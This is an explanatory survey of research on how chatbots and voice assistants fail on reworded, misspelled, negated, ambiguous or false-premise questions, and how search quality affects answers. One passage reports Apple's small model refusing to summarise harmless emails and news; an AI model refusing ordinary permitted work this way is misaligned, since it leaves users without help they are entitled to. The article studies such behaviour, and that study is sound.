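Rewording a question can change a model's answer if the right answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 45% and a wrong one 40%. If rewording the question moves four percentage points from the right answer to the wrong one, the wrong answer leads by 44% to 41%, and a system that always picks the likeliest answer switches to it. If the right answer had started at 95%, the same shift would not have changed the system's answer. Rewording is therefore most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the model has learned the fact only weakly.

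In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift inside a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would favour if it stopped at a given layer. In one example, the original question led the model to increasingly favour the right answer, "Greek", in the later layers. Two rewordings produced "film" and "English" instead.

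In the examples Yu and colleagues examined, the original and reworded questions produced similar preferences in the model's early and middle layers, and large differences appeared only in the layers near the end. This suggests that the model hadn't simply failed to process the unfamiliar wording. The researchers say these cases are illustrations and don't prove what causes the errors.

A separate experiment shows more clearly how much a model's knowledge depends on wording. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write eight versions of each question in a set of short factual questions, and discarded any that changed the meaning. Qwen3-8B answered at least one version correctly for 42.0% of the questions, but every version correctly for only 5.7%. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the gap is too wide to say that the model simply knows a fact or doesn't.

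The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on reworded questions paired with the right answers. The share of questions it answered correctly in every version rose to 18.3%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one version fell to 36.0%. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on facts it could already sometimes recall, rather than teaching it many new ones.

### How often rewording causes errors

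*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Each model answered about 300 easier and 300 harder questions, first in the original wording and then as reworded by the other model. The answer options stayed the same.

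When the questions were reworded, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on the easier questions and from 0.89 to 0.83 on the harder ones. Mistral's fell from 0.84 to 0.74 and from 0.75 to 0.69. On 300 questions, a drop of 0.06 is a net loss of 18 right answers, after counting the rewordings that turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The scores may have dropped because the models are sensitive to wording in general, or because they saw these public questions during training and partly memorised them. In the second case, the original scores were too high, and the drop is weaker evidence of how the models handle questions that users write themselves. Navarro Carranza raises this possibility but didn't check the training data. Some of the rewordings also added or lost information, which would make the models look less robust than they are.

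Cho and Watson (2025), in *MultiQ&A*, ran a far larger test at J.P. Morgan. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, reword each of 376,201 questions in five ways and answer all six versions. It got 68.6% of the original questions right and averaged 63.9% across all six versions, which implies about 63% on the rewordings, a drop of less than six points.

Worst-case accuracy was much lower, at 44.3%. So for about a quarter of all questions, the model answered the original correctly but got at least one rewording wrong. Even so, errors on different versions often fell on the same questions. If each version had an independent 63.9% chance of a right answer, the model would have answered all six versions correctly for only about 7% of the questions.

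The model was much more accurate when given a passage that contained the answer, scoring 92.1% on the original questions and 69.0% in the worst case. When it had to answer from memory without any options to choose from, it scored 55.9% and 32.9%.

Rewording wasn't the only reason the answers differed. Cho and Watson ran the model with a setting that made it choose among likely words partly at random, so the model might have answered some questions differently even if Cho and Watson had repeated the same wording six times. Some of the rewordings were also faulty. One question asked what breaks down decaying plants in moist forests, but one of its paraphrases asked what type of forest those organisms live in.

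### Rewordings designed to cause errors

Yu and colleagues had the models they ran always choose the most likely words, so that answers would not vary at random. To find difficult rewordings rather than typical ones, they trained a small model to reword questions and rewarded it when its version kept the meaning, differed from its other attempts and made a second model answer wrongly. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the meaning was the same.

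They then tested eight models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. The table shows, for five of the models, how often a single rewording led to a wrong answer and how often at least one of five rewordings did. SimpleQuestions contains short factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions.

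| Model | SimpleQuestions, one rewording | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one rewording | TruthfulQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Everyday rewordings should cause fewer errors than this. Besides the training, the instructions asked for confusing phrasing, and suggested double negatives, old-fashioned language and nested clauses. The test also starts from questions that the model got right, so it counts the answers that rewording makes wrong but not those it corrects.

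The small model's instructions may have mattered more than its training. When the untrained version reworded the TruthfulQA questions, 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers became wrong, compared with 45.5% after training. But a wrong answer counted only if the rewording kept the question's meaning, which the untrained version managed 65% of the time and the trained version 87%. Among rewordings that kept the meaning, the failure rates work out at roughly 47% for the untrained version and 52% for the trained one. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training for rewording, also reached about 52%.

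On SimpleQuestions with Qwen2.5-3B, the rewordings that caused errors were slightly longer and more complex on average than those that didn't, but not by enough to explain the failures. The researchers measured length by counting words and complexity by how deeply the grammatical structure was nested. The two groups overlapped heavily on both measures.

A developer therefore can't rely on sentence length to predict which questions a system will get wrong, and telling users to keep their questions short may not help much. Yu and colleagues do not identify what makes a wording difficult.

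### What this means for newer models

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since surpassed. GPT-5 did much better than the models with 7 billion parameters, and its results are a better guide to current chatbots. But it still gave a wrong answer to at least one of five rewordings for about a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items it had originally answered correctly.

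Newer models will probably do better still, but a stronger model isn't always more robust. DeepSeek-V3 answered 34% of the original SimpleQuestions items correctly and Qwen2.5-3B only 21%, yet a single rewording caused errors about equally often in both. Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, with failure rates of 38.1% on SimpleQuestions and 41.9% on TruthfulQA.

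DeepSeek-V3 differed from the smaller models in that its errors were concentrated on a smaller group of questions. A user who rephrased one of those questions would often get another wrong answer. When the number of rewordings went from one to five, DeepSeek-V3's failure rate on SimpleQuestions rose only from 39.8% to 51.4%, while Qwen2.5-3B's more than doubled.

Yu and colleagues also gave the models no passages to consult, whereas many deployed assistants search the web before answering. A good passage can make up for a model's unreliable recall of a fact, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the assistant first has to find that passage using the user's words.

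## Negation, missing details and false assumptions in questions

A system can sometimes answer a reworded question by matching a few key words and ignoring the rest. That doesn't work for "Which planets do not have moons?", because the opposite question has nearly the same key words. Other questions leave out a detail that the answer depends on, or assume something untrue. The system may receive every word of these questions correctly and still give a bad answer.

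### Simple questions that assistants got wrong

Over about 18 months, volunteers in 17 online workshops tried questions on whatever assistants they had, including Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Microsoft's Cortana and Samsung's Bixby. Doran and Dahl (2024) published the results in *It's Not Under the Lamppost*. They also put the questions to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini.

The collection contains 845 questions and remarks. Of these, 382 cover social topics such as companionship and crime, and the other 463 cover nine areas of language:

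| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time expressions | 92 | What will the date be next Tuesday? |
| Comparisons | 84 | Is Jupiter farther away from the sun than Saturn? |
| Stating a goal | 67 | I'd like to check on the weather in a few cities |
| Quantifiers such as "every" | 58 | Was every U.S. president married? |
| Either-or questions | 51 | Is Wednesday or Thursday a holiday? |
| Pronouns | 39 | Put milk on my shopping list and it should be skim milk |
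| Background about the user | 30 | I'm an American citizen, how can I legally work in Canada? |
| Negation | 23 | Which planets do not have moons? |
| Reasoning | 19 | Should I wear my wool sweater today? |

Doran and Dahl left out every question that a speech recogniser had transcribed incorrectly. The volunteers also tried a simpler version of a question first, to check that the assistant had access to the information. The wrong answers in this collection therefore probably occurred because the systems misinterpreted the questions, although the testers could not look inside the systems to confirm this.

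On the language questions, the older assistants gave about as many wrong answers as correct ones, and almost as many responses saying they could not answer. ChatGPT and Bard answered correctly nearly twice as often. But under a broader definition of success, which also counts partial answers, useful search results and requests for more detail, the best of the older assistants did about as well as the two chatbots.

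Doran and Dahl don't identify which assistant gave which answer. They also pool the results for all nine areas, so there is no separate score for negation, either-or questions, quantifiers or time. Even a separate negation score would be unreliable, because it would be based on 23 questions. Everyday users would probably see fewer failures than the volunteers, who were looking for weaknesses.

The individual mistakes are more useful to a developer than the totals. One older assistant answered "Are all people animals?" with "No, people are not animals." A chatbot correctly replied that not every planet has a moon, but listed Earth among the planets without one.

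One assistant answered the question "is this monday or tuesday" with "it's 2:50 p.m. many consider it to be the afternoon". The assistant was probably intent-based and chose the request type for the time of day. The second half of its reply sounds like a prepared answer to "Is it morning or afternoon?", which has the same structure. A request type for the time of day has no place for "Monday" or "Tuesday", so the assistant would have ignored both words. Some assistants responded differently to "is it Monday or Tuesday", which fits this explanation, because replacing "this" with "it" can change which pattern a request matches even though the meaning is the same to a person.

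Either-or questions are difficult for this design because a request type often accepts only one day. To answer "Is Tuesday a holiday or is Wednesday a holiday?", the assistant must look up two dates and compare them. One assistant apparently looked up only Tuesday and replied that there weren't any "Navy Birthday International Day for Disaster Risk Reduction holidays" on that date.

### How users' habits can hide failures

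Such simple questions still failed after more than ten years, even though assistant makers receive enormous numbers of real requests. Doran and Dahl suggest that users had learned to avoid them. When a question fails, the user tries a simpler one and sticks to what works. Questions the assistant can't answer then become rarer in the company's records, and engineers who rely on those records see less reason to fix the failures.

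This can make an assistant seem to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose it answers 90% of simple questions correctly but only 30% of difficult ones, and new users ask a difficult question 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 84%. If users become discouraged and ask difficult questions only 2% of the time, accuracy rises to almost 89%.

The argument is plausible, but Doran and Dahl's test can't confirm it. They had no access to the companies' records and acknowledge that the questions they tried may be rare in real use. People may have stopped asking such questions, or may never have asked them often. Developers may also have known about the failures and given them a low priority.

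The records do include people's first attempts, and Doran and Dahl recommend looking for users who repeat a question and for replies in which the assistant says it can't answer. That would still miss wrong answers that users believed and questions they had stopped asking.

A company could test the argument by following new users for a few weeks. If they ask fewer either-or questions over time, and the decline is steepest among those whose first attempts failed, the assistant has probably changed their habits. If new users hardly ever ask such questions from the start, the questions are simply rare.

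Chatbots may discourage people less from asking such questions again, because a user can reply "No, I meant only planets with no moons" and often get the right answer on the second attempt.

### Negation in newer models

Language models still have trouble with "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The second question can be answered with "Paris" but not "Madrid". The researchers counted how often models that answered the original question correctly repeated that answer for the negated one.

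Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 39.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52.0%. The rates for the six publicly downloadable models ranged from 37.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 71.1% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Larger versions of Gemma did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models did no better than the largest Gemma.

When a model did change its answer, the new answer was of the right kind at least 87% of the time (for example, another city rather than an unrelated word). Negation therefore usually didn't prevent the models from identifying the kind of answer needed.

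The researchers examined the internal workings of four of the downloadable models to find out what goes wrong. In the middle layers, "not" shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The shift weakens the parts of the network that recall "Madrid", strengthens those that represent the type of answer, and makes certain alternatives such as "Paris" more likely. When the researchers removed this shift from Gemma 3 12B, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

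So the model makes "Madrid" less likely, rather than working out that the answer is Madrid and then excluding it. This may not be enough if "Madrid" was very likely to begin with, which would explain why the models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Negation causes more trouble with facts that a model knows well, unlike rewording, which tends to cause errors on facts that it knows weakly.

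The models were also more likely to repeat an answer if it was the one they most often gave to negated questions. For example, a model that most often answers negated questions with "Paris" would be more likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?"

Few people would ask either of these questions, and a reader might assume that "not" was a typing error. The rates therefore don't show how often a chatbot fails on a natural question such as "Which of these painkillers doesn't contain aspirin?", where the user gives a list to choose from.

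*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation used "not" or a prefix such as "un-". It also cites Elkins and Chun (2026), who studied ethical decisions and found that publicly available models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation.

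### Questions with more than one right answer

"When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, although it looks like a complete question. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

For *AmbigQA* (2020), Min, Michael and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions people had typed into Google. Just over half of the questions set aside for testing had more than one answer.

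In a sample of 100 questions, the most common cause of ambiguity was an event that could mean more than one thing (39%), like the film's release. Another 27% were unclear about a property, such as whether the number of episodes in a series includes a special. In 23%, a name or description fitted more than one person or thing. "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" could refer to either of two American football players, one with 69.5 sacks and the other with 91.5.

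The annotators had to find as many answers as they could, so "over half" probably overstates the practical problem. Most people who ask about the film want the date it reached cinemas. But someone who asks about one Clay Matthews and gets the other's total has received a wrong answer.

The right answer can also depend on when or where someone asks. Zhang and Choi (2021) estimate in *SituatedQA* that this applies to about 16.5% of questions in the collection that Min and colleagues drew on. The player with the most three-point shots in the NBA was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. Other answers depend on who is asking, such as the American who wants to work in Canada or a US voter whose voting rules depend on their state.

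Zhang and Choi tested systems that searched an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. The systems were 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the training data was collected than on questions whose answers hadn't. Accuracy was also 10 points lower for rarely mentioned places than for frequently mentioned ones. These were 2021 systems, but the results show that a system can still give outdated answers when it has access to current pages.

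One simple remedy is to add the missing detail to the question, such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo". A phone assistant can often do this automatically because it has the date and the phone's location. But it may add the wrong place if someone on holiday in Spain asks when the shops close at home.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes questions that are obviously incomplete, such as "Who won?", from those that seem ambiguous only to someone who knows the facts. A system can detect the first kind from the words alone, but it has to find both dates to notice that the Harry Potter question is ambiguous.

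### The Oxford trial of medical questions

People may not know which details matter, especially when they ask about their health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined that they had the symptoms. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

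The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest could use any method they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing the right level of care than participants who used their own methods, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

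On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Many participants then left that condition out of their final answer, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 percentage points. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants weren't good at choosing between them.

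Missing details explain part of the first drop. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message lacked necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

Wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

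Doctors normally ask questions to learn what a patient has left out. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models are poorly prepared for this because their initial training teaches them to continue a given text, not to detect what is missing from it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticizes medical tests of models for usually starting with a complete description of the case, which skips the stage at which patients describe the problem themselves.

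Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient, but this didn't solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The trial's participants weren't ill, and its three models are now old, since it took place between August and October 2024. Newer models probably contain more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem even then. Closing the gap would require better questions and clearer advice from the models.

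### When to ask the user a question

Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often recognise an ambiguous question but answer it anyway. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from the collection built for *AmbigQA*. When they asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they gave the models the questions alone, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

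Supplying passages from Wikipedia made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie suspect that the models rarely ask because training rewards responses that people rate as helpful, and a direct answer usually looks more helpful than a question. But the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a system that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would annoy its users.

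The models in that study were no newer than GPT-4.1. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave newer models simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These were longer tasks, so the rates for ordinary questions may be quite different. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions successfully (3% compared with 11%), though the models also differ in other ways.

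Whether to ask depends on how likely the system is to guess the user's meaning, and how much a wrong guess would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *w* the time the user loses if it's wrong, and *d* the time it takes to answer a clarifying question. Asking saves time on average if:

(1 − *p*) × *w* > *d*

If a wrong guess wastes 30 seconds and a clarifying question takes five, the system should ask only if *p*, the probability that its guess is right, is below about 83%. If 95% of people who ask about the Harry Potter film want the date it reached cinemas, the system should just give that date. If the question is about chest pain, a wrong guess could endanger the user's health, so it may be worth asking even if the system is almost certain.

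This calculation assumes that asking leads to the right answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) notes that this requires the user to be able to answer the clarifying question and the model to then answer the clarified question correctly. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tests a similar rule, under which the model asks only if different interpretations have different answers and it can reliably give those answers.

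Under that rule, a model that has the total for only one Clay Matthews would give it without asking which one the user meant, and might mislead a fan of the other. Adding the player's full name to the answer would let the user notice the mistake without causing any delay.

A system can also give every answer and note which interpretation each belongs to, as Min and colleagues propose. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposes asking the user, and provides 5,653 ambiguous questions with a suitable clarifying question for each. Two dates are easy to show on a screen, but a long list is tedious to hear from a smart speaker. Doran and Dahl found that the chatbots they tested averaged 76 words per reply, compared with 11 for the older assistants, and suggest that covering several possibilities may be a way to avoid asking the user to clarify.

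A long reply to an incomplete medical question can be confusing. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered a vague question about dizziness with self-care advice, warnings about when to seek urgent help and a request for more information. It may be better to ask a few specific questions and include a brief safety warning, so that someone in danger doesn't have to wait for the full answer.

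### Why models accept false assumptions

A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question. For example, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes that Ukraine bombed it, and a system that gives a reason treats that as true.

People also adjust their beliefs to fit what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call "accommodation". *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that a listener can either go along with the assumption or interrupt the conversation to challenge it.

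Training is another reason language models answer a question without challenging its false assumption. In most of their training text, a "why" question is followed by a reason, so a reason is the most likely continuation. Later training rewards the model for doing what the user asked, which may also favour an explanation over an objection.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes earlier research in which models answering health questions agreed with false claims more often when the questions assumed those claims more strongly.

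A model may also accept an assumption that it would reject if someone asked about it directly. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models are less likely to correct a false claim when it is part of a routine task. One of its test requests is to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, but GPT-4 was released in 2023.

### How common the problem is

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false assumptions in 25% of questions collected from online forums where people go for information. People are especially likely to make false assumptions about unfamiliar topics, which are also the topics they most need to ask about. Systems at the time were moderately good at finding the assumptions in a question but struggled to judge whether those assumptions were true, largely because they couldn't find the right evidence.

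Newer models still have trouble with false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models on 350 ordinary open-ended questions about quantum computing and 350 with false premises. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4% on the ordinary questions and 64.9% on those with false premises, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.7% and 65.7%.

Small models differ widely in how often they invent answers to questions with false premises. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested Apple's model of about 3 billion parameters, which outside developers can use in their apps. It confidently invented answers to 69% of 110 such questions. The rates for three other small models were 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral.

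Apple's model was too permissive with false premises, yet it refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts such as emails and news, while the other three models refused none. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. The comparison with the other models may be somewhat unfair, because an invented answer counted only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 out of 100 or higher, and Apple's model nearly always gave itself about 99. The test is also weak evidence about Siri, which can search the web and use other models.

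### Chatbots, AI summaries and ordinary search compared

In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested how well chatbots and search engines handle foreign propaganda. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had.

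For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. It compared their responses with the AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and with ordinary results from those three search engines and Russia's Yandex.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the question about why Ukraine bombed the monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

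The AI summaries did worse than the chatbots overall but still debunked the stories more often than not. Google's debunked them most of the time, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and Bing for fewer than half.

To compare AI answers with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the false story. By this measure, chatbots failed least often and AI summaries most often, with ordinary search in between. But NPR counted a page of search results as a success if even one relevant link didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood. A user who clicked on a different link could still be misled, so the comparison is generous to ordinary search.

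A chatbot's answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An early challenge matters because people may not read to the end. In response to a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the false claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

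*MedRedFlag* (2026) measures separately whether an answer addresses the false assumption in a patient's question and whether it still gives the requested information as if the assumption were true. An answer that does both would look fine on the first measure alone.

Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The second objection is fair if we want to know how often users receive false answers, because the experiment used only 15 stories, all chosen because they were false. *CREPE* gives a better idea of how often people make false assumptions, but most of its questions weren't about stories that governments were promoting, and the systems it tested are long out of date.

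NewsGuard's audits show why it matters how testers count refusals. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while the share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining responses all debunked the claims, the debunking rate also rose, from 51% to 65%.

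*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time, while seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots failed more often mainly because they declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed, but it doesn't do the same harm as repeating the claim.

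### The cost of challenging too much

A system that checked the assumptions in every question before answering would sometimes challenge a true one. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that unreliable checking makes a system worse at answering ordinary questions.

Suppose a checker catches 80% of false assumptions but also wrongly challenges 10% of questions that have none. If 25% of questions contain a false assumption, as with the forum questions in *CREPE*, then out of 1,000 questions it correctly challenges 200 and wrongly challenges 75. For a smart speaker that mostly gets weather questions, the rate might be closer to 2%, in which case it correctly challenges 16 and wrongly challenges 98. The same checker could therefore improve answers on a forum but make a smart speaker worse.

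## Searching for evidence: how wording and bad pages change the answer

When an assistant searches for evidence, the wording and spelling of the question affect which pages it finds, and how much they matter depends on the search method. Some of those pages may be irrelevant, out of date or deliberately false, and their contents can end up in the answer.

### Two ways to search

The older method looks for passages that share words with the question. BM25, the usual formula for this, gives a passage points for each word of the question that it contains. Rare words earn more points than common ones, repetitions earn less and less, and long passages lose points because they contain more words by chance. The weight of a word is roughly:

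weight = log(*N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of passages in the collection, and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million passages, a word that appears in 100 of them has a weight of 4 (using logarithms to base 10), while a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.3. In "When is the next solar eclipse?", "eclipse" therefore counts for much more than "next". If the user types "eclpise", the best pages get no score for that word, and pages about solar panels may rank above them. The best pages may also score badly if the user asks when the moon will block out the sun.

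Vector retrieval, also called dense retrieval, can match texts that have no words in common. A model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and its training gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The system converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

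similarity = (*q*(1) × *p*(1) + … + *q*(*k*) × *p*(*k*)) / (length of *q* × length of *p*)

Here *q* and *p* are the vectors for the question and the passage, each with *k* numbers. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

When a question contains a typo, word matching loses the points for that word but scores the other words as usual. Vector search represents the whole question as a single vector, so the odd word fragments that a typo produces can change every number in the vector.

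### How a failed search lowers accuracy

Let *r* be the chance that the search finds a useful passage, *a* the system's accuracy when it does, and *b* its accuracy when it doesn't. The overall accuracy is:

*P*(correct) = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a system answers 95% of questions correctly when its search finds a useful passage and 30% when it doesn't. If the search finds one for 90% of questions, overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 88.5%. If users then word their questions differently and the search finds a useful passage for only 75% of them, accuracy falls to 78.75%. The answering model hasn't changed, so a developer who looked only at the final answers might replace the model when the search needs fixing.

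The loss is the fall in *r* multiplied by (*a* − *b*), which here is 0.15 × 0.65, or 9.75 percentage points. The loss is smaller for a model that can answer most of the questions from memory. If *b* were 0.80, the same fall in *r* would produce a loss of only 2.25 points.

The developer's instructions can also change *b*. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model told to answer only from the passages supplied. When given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 cases. With no passages, and therefore without that instruction, it was right 83.7% of the time. With ordinary search results, it was about six percentage points less accurate than with no search. It could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search failed to find the answer. The questions were about well-known people and things,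 which made the model's memory unusually useful. A chatbot that answers from a company's private documents could answer little from memory.

The formula is simplest to use if rewording affects only the search, but rewording can also change *a* and *b*. Testers therefore need to measure all three for each version of a question.

### Misspelled, padded and reworded searches

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested the search and the answering model separately and then together. The tests used four retrievers, three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and both general and biomedical questions. GPT-4o wrote some of the altered questions. It turned "when does the cannes film festival take place" into a 42-word message that also mentioned actors, film-makers and "the picturesque city of Cannes". Other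 software put typos into 10% or 25% of the words, as in "takr place".

Word matching handled typos better than vector retrieval did, but handled the padded questions worse. Padding probably harms word matching because words like "actors" can raise a passage's score even if the passage doesn't contain the festival's dates. On the biomedical questions, padding harmed word matching more than typos in a quarter of the words did. A more formal tone had the least effect on both methods.

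Typos also made the language models much less accurate when they had to answer from memory. Given the right passage, they mostly recovered, especially at the lower typo rate. In the formula, typos reduced *b* more than *a*, so a misspelled question is most likely to fail if the search fails too.

*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) found that typos in some words harm vector retrieval more than typos in others. The same is true of the answering models.

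The results in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) show how much a whole system can lose. The systems it tested decide for themselves when to search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a vector retriever, when the decision to search depended on the probabilities the model gave to its words:

| Model and question set | Original | Misspelled | Reworded by people |
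|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.6 | 23.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 27.6 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| QwQ-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 |

Grammatical errors lowered Llama's score by only two points on the first set of questions, but rewording by people more than halved it. The systems ran about two searches per question whatever the wording, so they did not make up for poor results by searching more often. The scores combine errors in searching with errors in answering, so they don't show how much of the loss came from each.

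Some newer retrievers produce their vectors with large language models instead of smaller models like BERT. According to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), changing one word affects short keyword searches more than long questions, because a long question often contains other words that help find the same pages. The newer and older retrievers differed much more on misspellings than on some other changes, so a developer who switches to a new retriever should repeat the spelling tests.

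Developers can train vector retrievers to give a misspelled question nearly the same vector as the correctly spelled one. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) also required the vectors of different questions to stay apart. Without this requirement, the vector for a misspelling of "Celexa" might end up close to that of "Celexa" but even closer to that of "Celebrex". *QE-RAG* (2025) trained a retriever on a set of questions, 20% of which contained errors, and found that retrieving the right documents for such questions makes the whole system more robust.

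### A chatbot for health workers in India

In *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots*, Kumar, Reddy and Reddy tested a chatbot for community health workers in India who look after mothers and children. Public health specialists wrote 509 questions from the government's training manuals, such as when a pregnant woman should make her fourth clinic visit. The researchers then produced 48,828 altered versions using typos, split words, sound-alike words, misspelled medical terms and paraphrases. They tested five language models with the same vector retriever.

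The chatbot retrieved five pages for each question. Every kind of change made the right page less likely to be among them. The drop ranged from 4 percentage points for added letters to 8 for sound-alike words. Kumar and colleagues report an average drop of 4%, but their figures for the separate changes average nearly 6 points.

The chatbot had instructions to answer only from these pages and, if they didn't contain the answer, to say so and ask the user to rephrase the question. The altered questions led to 12% to 17% more of these "no answer" replies, depending on the model. Sound-alike words caused the largest increase, at 22% to 27%, and paraphrases caused the smallest for most models.

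When the chatbot did answer, altering the question made little difference to the quality of its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's answers scored 0.73 for agreement with the specialists' answers, for both original and altered questions. The other four models scored lower, but their scores fell by only 0.02 or 0.03 when the questions were altered. Most of the harm therefore came when health workers got no answer even though the manuals contained one.

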